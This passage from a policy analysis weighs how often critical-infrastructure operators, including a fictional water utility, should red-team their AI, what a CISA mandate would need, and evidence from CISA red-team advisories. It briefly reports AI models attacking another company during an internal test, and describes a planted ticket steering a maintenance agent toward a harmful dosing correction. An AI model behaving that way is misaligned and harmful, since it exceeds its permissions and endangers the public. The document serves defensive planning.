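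Cheaper tests justify shorter intervals, but the best interval falls only with the square root of the cost per test. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent from the security company Dreadnode. A tester tells it the objective in plain English, and it writes the attack scripts, runs them and collects the results. According to the paper's subtitle, this cuts red teaming "from weeks to hours", though Dreadnode has an obvious interest in that claim. If such a tool reduced the cost of a test from $200,000 to $2,000, the best interval would fall from six months to about 18 days, and the yearly cost from $800,000 to $80,000. That is a strong argument for continuous testing, but only for the flaws the tool can find.

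### When a test misses half the flaws

Now suppose each test has only a 50% chance of finding any given flaw. Half the flaws are found at the first test after they arise, a quarter at the second, an eighth at the third, and so on. The average flaw stays open one interval longer than before, for 1.5*T* instead of 0.5*T*. The yearly cost becomes *C*/*T* + 1.5*rLT*, and the best interval falls to √(*C*/(1.5*rL*)), or about 3.5 months. At that interval, the operator would pay about $1.4 million a year, compared with $1.6 million if it kept testing every six months.

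This assumes that each test has a 50% chance of finding any given flaw that earlier tests missed. But testers may use the same methods every time, and those methods may be unable to find half the flaws. Those flaws would accumulate however often the tests ran. Only two findable flaws would arise each year, so the best interval for finding them would lengthen to about 8.5 months.

The same detection rate can be a reason to test more often or less often, depending on why the tests miss flaws. An operator can investigate this by having a second team attack the same version with different techniques. If that team finds many flaws that the usual testers missed, the operator should spend its money on more varied tests before more frequent ones.

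### Research on inspection intervals

Long before AI, engineers had to decide how often to check equipment that can fail without anyone noticing. Kamins (1960), in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures*, looked for the interval that would give military systems the most readiness for the money, and compared periodic checks with continuous monitoring. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimises the same sum as the model above, the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failures. It also derives a schedule that limits the worst case when the probability of failure is unknown, which is closer to the situation of an operator with a new AI system.

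A hospital's standby generator is a good comparison for an AI system, because staff may not learn that it has failed until they check it or the power goes out. *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (Nakagawa, 1980) gives examples in which a generator lasts 2,000 hours on average, a check costs $3, a repair costs $30 and the mains supply fails about six times a year. If a dead generator during a power cut costs $150, the best interval between checks is 594 hours, or about 25 days. At $350, it falls to 318 hours, or about 13 days. These figures assume that a check doesn't make the generator any newer, just as a red-team test doesn't by itself make an AI system any safer.

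Nakagawa also looked for the longest test interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator in a power cut below a chosen limit. The same approach can be used to limit how often the large operator has an open flaw. If four flaws a year arise at random and six-monthly tests find all of them, at least one flaw is open 57% of the time. To reduce that to 10%, the operator would have to test about every 20 days, at a cost of roughly $3.7 million a year. It would do better to make open flaws less harmful, for example by removing permissions or adding an independent meter.

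Research on software patches supports running some tests on a schedule and others in response to changes. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams simulated organisations that could install patches on a regular schedule or as soon as they arrived, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*. Military organisations, which were less sensitive to cost, tended to patch their networks immediately. But both military and financial organisations avoided patching individual users' machines immediately, because unscheduled patches to them were expensive. By the same logic, an operator should run cheap automated tests after every change and schedule the expensive human-led ones.

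Ioannidis and colleagues also describe earlier work which found that total losses are lowest when a software maker releases patches in step with its customer's regular patching cycle. Larkmere could similarly ask its AI supplier to hold non-urgent changes until an agreed date each quarter, so that one test could cover several of them.

### Where the model fails

Attackers adapt, but the model treats attacks as a steady background cost. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, by Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, studies FlipIt, a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for control of a computer. Either can move to seize it at any time for a fixed cost, and neither knows who is in control until they move. If the defender moves on a fixed schedule and the attacker can discover when the last move took place, the attacker moves right after the defender and keeps control almost all the time.

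The researchers therefore recommend random timing, frequent monitoring, and systems that are cheap to clean and expensive to attack. They measure the defender's benefit as the share of time the defender is in control minus the cost of its moves. In one version of the game with randomised timing, this benefit rose from about 0.13 when both sides' moves cost the same to 0.75 when the attacker's moves cost four times as much as the defender's.

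A red-team test finds flaws but doesn't automatically remove an intruder, so it is not quite the same as a move in FlipIt. *Are We Compromised?* (Pham and Cid, 2012) comes closer to modeling a test by letting players check who is in control before deciding whether to move. The warning about predictable dates still applies to any public utility whose testing contract anyone can read, because an intruder who knows the date can lie low during the test and return afterwards.

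Flaws also don't arise at a constant rate. Hiroshima University's *When should a security patch be released?* explains that discoveries of software vulnerabilities cluster shortly after a release. Suppose the large operator gets two updates a year, each with two new flaws. If it tests right after each update, it pays $400,000 a year for tests and almost nothing for open flaws. If it tests just before each update, the tests cost the same, but every flaw stays open for about six months, which adds $800,000 and triples the total.

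The cost of an open flaw can also rise suddenly. If someone publishes an attack that makes a flaw ten times as costly, waiting three months for a scheduled test costs $1 million, five times as much as testing immediately.

Skilled testers are scarce, but in the model, an operator can always hire them at the same price. A team that can finish four tests a year can serve twelve operators that test every three years, but only two that test every six months. Moving every operator from the longer interval to the shorter one would require six times as many teams. Prices would probably rise, and many of the new testers would be inexperienced, so each test might find less.

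If each repair takes three months, the large operator loses another $400,000 a year however often it tests. Cutting repair time to one month would save about $267,000 a year, more than the $200,000 it would save by testing every six months instead of every year. When repairs take longer than the interval between tests, testers find the same flaws again. The operator should then spend less on testing and more on repairs, and restrict the AI until the flaws are fixed.

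Operators can also install patches too soon. Ioannidis and colleagues cite earlier research that found the best time to install a patch was 10 to 30 days after its release, because early patches were sometimes defective. That research predates AI tools that can find and exploit flaws quickly, so waiting is probably riskier now.

### Proposed audits and lapsed plans

Two House members released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would require large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, to hire a licensed independent auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A federal official could order more audits when necessary, including after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to a model. The requirement would cover developers with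 more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

The draft therefore combines a regular schedule with triggers, as the payment-card standard did. The draft's audits would examine how a developer manages catastrophic risks, without attacking any operator's systems. The match with the six months in the model above is a coincidence.

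The same two House members introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would instead require large developers to undergo an annual audit, and the largest of them to also retain an independent organisation for ongoing assessment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

A rule that sets an interval doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep to it. National Security Memorandum 22, issued in 2024, called for CISA and the sector agencies to update the cybersecurity plan for each of the 16 infrastructure sectors every two years. In many cases they have not done so, and some plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Those plans were about eight years old or more when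 the memorandum came out, and they were not updated in the two years that followed.

Warner's office says his bill would require new plans within nine months, while Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* gives the deadline as one year. After that, the two-year cycle would resume. But if agencies face no consequences for missing the deadline, the new cycle could lapse like the old one. Red-team tests are harder to keep up than written plans because they cost more and the results can be embarrassing.

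### A schedule for Larkmere

Larkmere is much smaller than the operator in the model. Suppose its automated tests catch most new flaws but miss about one a year that only people would find. If each missed flaw costs $80,000 for every year it stays open, and a human-led test on the simulator costs $40,000, the best interval between human-led tests is one year. These figures are also illustrative.

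The control team picks each gap between tests at random, from 9 to 15 months, to make the date harder to predict. On average, this leaves a flaw open only about four days longer than testing exactly once a year. The human testers use new techniques each time, and any attack that works goes into the weekly set. The utility also adds recent ordinary tickets so that the set keeps resembling the agent's real work.

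Larkmere's managers decide in advance what happens if a test is late. After 30 days, the agent can no longer propose settings and can only summarise tickets until the test takes place. The operations manager also has to explain the delay to the town council. This gives staff who find the agent useful a reason to get the test done.

| When | What Larkmere does | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Runs the stored tickets and a batch of new automated attacks against the offline copy, and compares the results with earlier weeks | Software, with an engineer who reads the results |
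| Before a planned change goes live | Runs the matching test from the table of triggers, and keeps the old version until the new one passes | The engineer, with the supplier's help |
| When the weekly run suggests an unannounced change | Limits the agent to summaries, asks the supplier what changed and repeats the tests | The engineer and the head of water quality |
| Within a week of learning of a relevant published attack | Tries it on the offline copy, and restricts the agent immediately if it works | The engineer |
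| Every 9 to 15 months, on a date drawn at random | Holds a human-led test on the simulated plant and the operators' training simulator | Outside testers |
| Every three years, and after a major change to the control room or its procedures | Sends a forged supplier notice to the real ticket desk and night shift, under the agreed rules of engagement | Outside testers and the control team |
| After each repair | Retests with new attacks before lifting any restriction | A tester who did not take part in the original test |

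## What a CISA mandate would have to say

Larkmere's managers set their own testing schedule, and next year's managers could drop it. CISA couldn't stop them, because it has no general power to make a private company or a town test anything. A mandate would have to come from Congress, a regulator that already has authority over the sector, or conditions the government attaches to its money.

### What CISA can order today

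CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which *BOD 26-04* (2026) defines as "a compulsory direction" to federal departments and agencies. These directives don't apply to companies. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," said Chris Butera, CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

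Directive 26-04 came out on 10 June 2026, eight days after the White House told CISA to issue directives that would speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. It makes agencies ask four questions about each known software flaw:

- Can the public reach the affected machine, for instance over the internet?
- Are attackers already exploiting the flaw?
- Can they automate the attack?
- Would it give them total control of the machine, or only partial control?

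Butera said agencies must patch a flaw within three days if it has three or more of these attributes. Only 1% of agencies' flaws fell into that group, and more than 60% could wait for the next routine update. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines.

A directive can influence organisations it doesn't bind. WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape* (2026) told water utilities about the directive the next day. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, is requiring its suppliers to adopt matching rules by 7 December. Wiley Rein's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns that companies may mistake them for a schedule everyone should follow.

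Federal agencies often don't follow CISA's directives, even though they must. A December 2024 directive gave them until June 2025 to adopt secure settings for their cloud software. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all of the settings by then, and 78 still hadn't by February 2026. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general blamed CISA's lack of power to enforce its directives. If CISA can't make other federal agencies change their settings, a rule for thousands of private and municipal operators will need an enforcer who can inspect them and penalize violations.

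CISA could, however, order red-team tests of AI in the government's own facilities right away. The Interior Department runs Hoover Dam, and other civilian agencies run hospitals and laboratories. In October, a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators asked CISA for a directive on federal operational technology (Starks, 2026, *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*). Michael Garcia, the coalition's policy director, said a directive would show that the government was "taking its own medicine" and signal to private operators what to ask of their suppliers.

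The coalition wants the directive to cover basics, such as naming an official responsible for these systems at each agency. These basics have to come first, because an agency that doesn't know which controllers it owns can't identify the ones that use AI. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) found that only seven of 22 large civilian agencies had met all the requirements for listing their networked devices, two years after the first lists were due.

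### The incident-reporting rule

CISA is close to getting some power over private operators. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required it to write a rule on reporting cyberattacks. Operators would have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and sent it to the White House on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*).

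The final text isn't public. Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) lists the disputes over the earlier proposal, including who must report, what triggers a report, how long companies must keep records and how the rule fits with other rules. It is unclear how much CISA changed in response.

CIRCIA doesn't let CISA order a test. It also exempts from reporting any event that someone causes in good faith at the system owner's request, so an operator doesn't have to report a red team's success. But if Larkmere's testers found signs of a serious break-in by somebody else, the 72-hour reporting period would start.

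If a company fails to report, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to sue. Congress exempted state and local bodies from these measures, so CISA couldn't use them against Larkmere, which the town owns. A testing mandate with the same exemption would be hard to enforce against the public utilities that supply most Americans' water.

### Three routes to a mandate

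Congress could pass a law that lets CISA require tests. It has given the agency regulatory power before. Until Congress let the law behind the programme expire in July 2023, CISA regulated security at more than 3,000 sites that held dangerous chemicals, and it could inspect and fine them. A new law would probably take a long time to pass, but it could cover every sector, and only Congress can protect test reports from lawsuits and public-records requests nationwide.

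CISA could instead write a testing standard for other regulators to put into their own rules. The TSA could probably adopt it fastest for pipelines and railways, because its directives last for short periods. The standard would fit naturally in CISA's voluntary performance goals, since the 2022 version already recommended regular tests by outsiders, some of them unannounced.

This route requires a regulator with enough authority over the sector, and the water sector may not have one. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems. Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri sued, and the American Water Works Association and the National Rural Water Association joined them. A federal appeals court put the policy on hold, and the EPA withdrew it that October. A mandate that relied on existing regulators would therefore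 probably not cover Larkmere.

The government could also attach conditions to grants and contracts. Larkmere might have to test its controller if it borrowed from a federally supported loan fund to build a new treatment plant, but a utility that never borrowed could ignore the condition.

Contracts are a better way to reach suppliers. *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes coming rules that will make contractors follow federal security standards and report breaches within 72 hours. The government could likewise refuse to buy from any AI supplier that forbids its infrastructure customers from red-teaming its products, which would benefit Larkmere without requiring it to do anything.

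These routes can be combined. Contracts could secure the suppliers' cooperation, and existing regulators could cover pipelines, railways and electricity, while Congress worked on water and legal protection.

### Which operators and which AI systems

A rule would first have to define which operators it covers. A size threshold is easy to check, but size alone would include a large city that uses AI only to answer billing questions and doesn't need a red team. The 2018 water law and CISA's 2024 proposal for the reporting rule both use a threshold of 3,300 people. A workable rule would cover operators above the threshold whose AI could contribute to a serious, defined harm. Every operator above the threshold would first have to list its AI systems, and given GAO's findings, a deadline of only a few months would be unrealistic.

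**Which AI systems the rule covers** should depend on what the systems can do. The federal definition of AI is so broad that applying the rule to every system that meets it would waste most of the effort.

| What the AI can do | Example at Larkmere | Minimum duty |
|---|---|---|
| Change equipment settings without approval | The dosing controller | A red-team test at least every three years, and a test of each significant change |
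| Influence people's safety decisions, including by staying silent | The alarm and the maintenance agent | The same, with the staff who rely on the AI included in the test |
| Neither | A chatbot that answers billing questions | An entry in the list of AI systems |

Unlike the electricity standards, the rule should cover AI even if its errors take weeks to cause harm.

The rule also has to define red teaming. Spring and Bawa's definition is too loose for a mandate, so the rule should require testers to choose an attacker's goal and try to reach it.

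### When to test, and who does it

A mandate would have to settle whether Congress or CISA sets the **triggers and intervals** for testing. An interval in a statute is hard to change, and the best one depends on costs that nobody knows well. Congress could require the main test at least every three years and let CISA shorten that interval. The operator would also test the AI system before giving it a new model version, tool or permission. The operator could pick the date of the main test at random and tell the regulator afterwards, so that an intruder couldn't find the date in public records and plan around it.

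**Rules on tester qualifications and independence** must balance cost against trust. At least one tester should have attacked the same kind of AI before, which DORA, the EU's law for financial firms, doesn't require. Another should know the plant's equipment. A large grid operator may have an excellent team of its own, which the rule could let it use for two of every three tests, as DORA does for most firms. Larkmere has only a few engineers and would need outsiders every time. Nobody who sells the AI, or products to defend it, should lead the test.

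A mandate could make either the operator or the supplier responsible for **access to the AI system for testing**. DORA makes banks write testing rights into their contracts. A large bank can insist on such terms, but a small town's waterworks probably can't, so the supplier should be responsible. The supplier would have to provide a test account with the version the customer uses, announce changes in advance and promise not to suspend customers for authorised attacks. If fifty waterworks bought the same agent, the supplier could arrange one shared test of it, and each utility would then test only its own permissions, approval screen and staff.

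Safety limits matter more when tests are compulsory, because operators who fear an outage can't decline. Testers should use copies and simulators by default and keep AI attack agents off any machine connected to the plant. An engineer who thinks a method is unsafe should be able to refuse it in writing. Inspectors should read these refusals, since an operator could use them to keep testers away from its weakest system.

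### Reporting and repairs

The mandate's **reporting** rules would have to set how much the regulator sees. A full red-team report would help an attacker who obtained it, so the operator should keep it and send the regulator only a short summary within, say, 60 days, listing the version tested, the attackers' goals, the number of attempts and successes, and the planned repairs. If Larkmere's test found a dangerous flaw in a product that other operators use, Larkmere should tell the supplier and CISA within 72 hours. CISA could then warn the other users without naming Larkmere.

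**Repair deadlines** are harder to write for AI than for ordinary software. Suppose CISA applied directive 26-04's four questions to a planted ticket that makes Larkmere's agent propose a harmful meter correction:

- Anyone can email the ticket desk, so the agent is exposed.
- Attackers can easily automate the emails.
- The agent can only propose settings, so an attacker gains partial control at most.
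- CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws lists weaknesses in named software products, so it is unlikely to contain a sentence that fools one utility's agent.

The flaw has only two of the four attributes, so the three-day deadline wouldn't apply, even though the attack could leave drinking water underdosed. Flaws in learned behaviour also rarely have a patch, and Wiley Rein points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws without one.

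The rule should therefore set a short deadline for containment. Within three days of learning that an attack can cause the defined harm, the operator would have to remove the permission, add a manual check or switch the AI off. The supplier could take longer to repair the system, but the restriction would stay until the system passed a retest with new attacks. The operator would have to state in advance what attack success rate it would accept. The rule shouldn't require a rate of zero, because no finite number of trials can prove that an attack will never succeed.

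### Legal protection and penalties

CIRCIA is a good model for confidentiality and liability protection. It exempts incident reports from public-records laws, bars lawsuits based on the act of reporting, and generally stops regulators from punishing a company based solely on its report. A testing rule could give the same protection to test summaries and to the full report the operator keeps on file. The protection shouldn't cover an operator that knows about a flaw that could lead to serious harm and doesn't fix it.

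Operators already worry about their legal protection. In November, their associations asked Congress to renew the 2015 information-sharing law for ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). The law's protections expire on 11 December 2026, according to the newsletter CyberEyeQ.

Fines are an awkward **penalty** for a town's waterworks, because its customers end up paying them. Larkmere's rule for late tests would work better. It suspends the AI's authority to set or propose anything until the test takes place. Fines would still suit false reports and suppliers that refuse access. A sector regulator should impose them, since operators might stop inviting CISA's testers if CISA could also fine them.

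### What the rule would cost Larkmere

**Funding** is the last element, and a mandate would have to say whether customers or taxpayers pay. There seems to be no published estimate of what it costs a small utility to red-team its AI. The figures below are fictional, as is the town. They assume that Larkmere serves 12,000 people through 4,800 connections and that staff time costs $75 an hour.

| Duty | Assumption | Average cost per year |
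|---|---|---|
| Human-led test on a simulator | $40,000 every three years | $13,300 |
| Retest after repairs | $9,000 every three years | $3,000 |
| Planning and taking part in the test | 120 staff hours every three years | $3,000 |
| Tests of changes | Four a year, 20 staff hours each | $6,000 |
| List of AI systems, summaries and repair records | 60 staff hours a year | $4,500 |
| Test account and rented machines | Yearly fee | $6,000 |
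| **Total** | | **$35,800** |

That is about $7.50 a year per connection. The 180 hours of staff time are less than a quarter of what TSA estimates for each pipeline operator under its cybersecurity rules. But most of these costs don't fall with a utility's size. A utility with 400 connections would pay about $90 per connection for the same work, which is a good reason to exempt or subsidise the smallest ones.

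The estimate leaves out the simulator, which could cost more than everything else in the table. A rule that required simulator tests would have to let utilities share a simulator or accept simpler tests on copies. Larkmere's managers chose a much more thorough schedule than the legal minimum would require, with weekly automated attacks and a human-led test about once a year. On the same assumptions, that schedule would cost roughly $82,000, not counting the occasional live test.

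### The 2026 proposals

Six proposals from 2026 deal with AI and security, and none would require an operator to red-team its AI.

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act, concerns the government's own planning. It would require CISA to update the sector plans and assess each sector's risk from threats such as AI-enhanced cyberattacks and weaknesses in the AI supply chain, according to Warner's office. Those assessments could help CISA decide which operators a mandate should cover.

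The AI Cyber Defense Act offers money and help to operators that apply. The AI it provides could "test for" vulnerabilities, Starks reports, but no operator would have to use it. If Congress provided the full $100 million over five years and CISA spent it all on tests like Larkmere's, the money would pay for tests at about 560 similar utilities a year.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA the most power over private companies. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. The bill would require developers to have a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in an emergency. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that CISA would decide which companies,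 models and incidents the law covers. A developer without a working kill switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million.

The bill would also make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. It would generally apply to AI that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Larkmere would have no duties under the bill, but if the department shut down the model behind the maintenance agent, the agent would stop without warning. An operator's tests should therefore include the sudden loss of its AI.

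The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would have NIST write standards and best practices for AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Gottheimer's office argues in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) that most organisations can't tell how many unauthorised agents run on their systems or what those agents can access. The standards could help operators list their AI systems.

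The draft Great American AI Act includes two elements that an operator mandate would need. The government would license auditors, and large AI developers would have to give them enough access to do their work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the bill would also give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI) $300 million over three years and create testbeds for finding weaknesses in AI models. These provisions apply to AI developers, not infrastructure operators. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and its override of state AI laws was a main complaint.

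Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published in October, proposes the most extensive testing. The government and outside groups would continuously test the most advanced models against NIST standards, and independent auditors would check compliance. The framework isn't yet a bill, and a committee aide quoted in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) said the penalties were undecided and could be civil or criminal.

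| Proposal | Who would have new duties | What an operator mandate could borrow |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's sector-plan bill | CISA and the sector agencies | Risk assessments for choosing which operators to cover |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | CISA | Funding, with small and public operators first |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large AI developers | CISA's power to set coverage, incident reporting, daily fines |
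| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | Standards for finding and controlling agents |
| Great American AI Act | Large AI developers and federal agencies | Licensed auditors with a right of access |
| Cantwell's framework | Developers of the most advanced models | Continuous testing by government and third parties |

No other known bill would impose such a duty on operators. In February, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed bills on subjects such as chatbots, chip exports, deepfakes and liability for AI developers. The tracker is selective and older than the six proposals, so a little-noticed bill could be missing from it.

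### The case for compulsion

Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to make AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They were writing about AI models, but the case for mandatory testing also applies to infrastructure operators, who can avoid learning how weak their plants are if testing is voluntary.

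A better argument for covering operators is that, acting alone, they will tend to test less than the public would want. Butera said of incident reports that "one organization's detection is another's protection," and the same applies to tests. If Larkmere pays for a test and finds a flaw in a widely used agent, every other waterworks with that agent benefits for free. Larkmere's customers would suffer most from an attack, but they don't decide how much the utility spends on preventing one.

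Subsidies, which the AI Cyber Defense Act proposes, could correct part of this without compulsion. But an operator that worries the results will lead to embarrassment or a lawsuit may refuse even a free test. This is a reason for legal protection as well as a mandate.

### The case against

Since nobody has formally proposed this mandate, the objections come from people arguing about similar rules.

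The White House's June order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" of AI and rules out mandatory licences for new models. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as a way to speed up cooperation rather than a comprehensive set of rules. A requirement to test a chlorine controller wouldn't delay the release of any model, so it fits the order's wording, though perhaps not its spirit.

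The most serious objection is the cost to small utilities. The two water associations that fought the EPA in 2023 represent many operators with few staff, and Gottheimer himself says that many communities lack the money to find and fix their vulnerabilities. A threshold and subsidies answer much of this objection. The American Water Works Association has also supported a bill to create a water standards body modelled on the one for electricity, so its objection seems to be partly about who writes the rules. A mandate that water engineers helped to write might meet less resistance.

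Wiley Rein's worry that companies will copy a federal deadline whether or not it suits them is a version of the box-ticking objection. An operator could hire a cheap team, give it an easy goal and file a perfect summary. Regulators could discourage this by sending a second team to a few randomly chosen operators each year and comparing the findings. These checks would be expensive, and a regulator that can't afford them should expect some tests to be worthless.

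Skilled testers are scarce. Agencies told GAO that technical and resource constraints and competing priorities had kept them from finishing their device lists, a much easier task than attacking AI. CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). If a rule required 3,000 operators to undergo a human-led test every three years, testers would have to complete 1,000 a year. If each team completed ten a year, that would take 100 teams that understand both AI and industrial equipment. The rule could start with AI that controls equipment directly and expand as more people learn the work. Shared tests of common products would also reduce the number of tests needed.

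A mandate could also create a store of secret weaknesses. Morgan Lewis advises companies that share AI models with the government to consider confidentiality and the risk from insiders, and operators would have the same concerns about test reports. In January 2024, intruders broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments and plans. CISA found no evidence that the intruders stole the data, but it had to warn the companies that the intruders might have seen it.

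If operators kept the full reports and sent CISA only summaries, a thief who broke into the agency's systems would get far less. CISA would still receive the urgent reports about flaws in widely used products, and some of those flaws could take months to repair. CISA should store these reports separately and delete the attack details once the repair has passed its retest.

Operators also complain about overlapping rules. Patrick Miller writes in Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Testing could create the same problem, since a company that runs both a pipeline and a power station might have to test the same AI twice for two regulators. The law could prevent this by requiring every federal regulator to accept a test that meets CISA's standard.

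Officials have promised similar coordination for incident reports. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). If operators still have to report the same incident several times once the final rule is out, they will have good reason to doubt that one test would satisfy everybody.

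## Evidence on whether the exercises improve resilience

A testing mandate is worth its cost only if tests make operators more resilient. People who say they do are usually making three claims, and the evidence for each differs. There is strong evidence that tests find weaknesses, mixed evidence that organisations fix them, and almost no evidence on whether later attacks do less harm.

| Claim | Conventional networks | AI models and agents | AI that controls infrastructure |
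|---|---|---|---|
| Tests find weaknesses | Strong | Strong | Moderate, from simulations and testbeds |
| Organisations fix them | Moderate: some well-documented repairs, and some flaws left open after several warnings | Moderate: attacks succeed less often, but new attacks often get through | Weak, from simulations only |
| Later attacks do less harm | Very weak | Very weak | None |

### The August 2026 advisory

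On 25 August 2026 CISA published the results of simultaneous red-team tests on two organizations that had asked to be tested. Organization A provides government services and Organization B is a water utility. CISA's team used similar methods against both and took over each one's domain, the system that controls staff accounts and passwords, but only the utility's defenders noticed the intrusion.

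At the government organisation, the team found a web application that still had its default passwords, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and got onto four workstations. A misconfigured certificate system then let them impersonate other users, including administrators. The team used passwords and cloud keys that staff had stored in plain text to reach three sensitive business systems.

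*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the team also read the security staff's email and recorded their keystrokes and screens to see whether anyone had noticed, and found that nobody had. The team's activity had set off alerts, but they were buried under thousands of false alarms, many rated more severe. Staff looked at one set of genuine alerts, couldn't work out who owned the server involved, and marked it as a false alarm. The organisation had several security centres that couldn't see one another's tools, and its analysts had no written procedure for raising a concern.

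At the water utility, three employees clicked on a malicious link. Defenders isolated the employees' machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to Starks (2026) in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*. CISA then switched to an assumed breach, a test that starts with the red team already inside. The few people at the utility who knew about the test ran CISA's software on an ordinary machine, which gave the team the access it would have had if the defenders had missed the intrusion.

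From there, the team found a readable password for an account with privileges over the domain. It also reached a gateway computer between the office network and the plant's controls. The gateway had no outbound internet access, so the team couldn't control it remotely, and the defenders isolated it. The team never entered the control systems. It got further in the cloud, where it re-enabled a disabled account that owned an application with access to everyone's email. It could then open every employee's mailbox from the public internet. The utility's tools flagged some of this activity, but only after the team had got in.

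### What two cases can show

The team exploited serious weaknesses at both organisations. The tests also showed that fast isolation can stop an intruder who has just got in by phishing. The team compromised the utility's domain only after insiders gave it a second starting point. A real attacker wouldn't get that help, but could keep sending phishing emails until one infection went unnoticed.

It is harder to say why the utility did better. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) credits defenders who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly, rather than a bigger budget. WaterISAC is the water sector's information-sharing centre, so it may favour utilities, but CISA gives a similar explanation, and it is plausible. Still, the two organisations differ in many ways, and the attacks weren't identical. The red team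 sent its phishing emails to the government organisation from a genuine internal address, an advantage it doesn't seem to have had at the utility.

The two cases can't show whether testing helps. CISA has no earlier result for either organisation to compare with, and it has published no follow-up. To find out whether the government organisation improved, CISA would have to attack it again in a year or so with different methods. Both tests also targeted conventional networks, so they provide no direct evidence about AI.

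### The same weaknesses in five organisations

CISA published one earlier red-team advisory in 2023 and two in 2024. Its team took over the domain in each of those tests too.

| Advisory | Organisation | Readable passwords or keys | Risky permissions or settings | Did defenders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Large infrastructure organisation | In scripts and a text file | Ordinary users had administrator rights on important servers | Not during the covert attack |
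| July 2024 | Federal agency | In a former employee's file | Administrator accounts worked on too many systems | Not for five months |
| November 2024 | Infrastructure organisation | In shared folders | One setting exposed hundreds of users' files | Partly, after CISA reported how it got in |
| August 2026 | Government services (A) | In database files and cloud keys | Any user could add machines to the domain | No |
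| August 2026 | Water utility (B) | In a software-distribution file | A service account had power over the domain | Yes, within 2 to 20 minutes at first |

CISA tested a different organisation each time, so the repetition shows that these weaknesses are common, not that organisations ignore their own results. CISA also publishes few of its tests and may choose the most instructive ones, so five takeovers out of five is not a reliable success rate.

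The first of these organisations provides the best hint that regular testing helps. CISA (2023) reported that the organisation already ran penetration tests and adversarial assessments and spent money addressing what they found. The red team searched more than three million of the organisation's internet addresses without finding an easy way in and couldn't crack any of the 610 service-account passwords it obtained, so it had to resort to phishing.

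Once inside, though, the team went unnoticed. It then staged 13 events that should have provoked a response, but ten provoked none. In the other three, defenders isolated one machine, antivirus software removed one file, and four users reported a fake ransomware attack.

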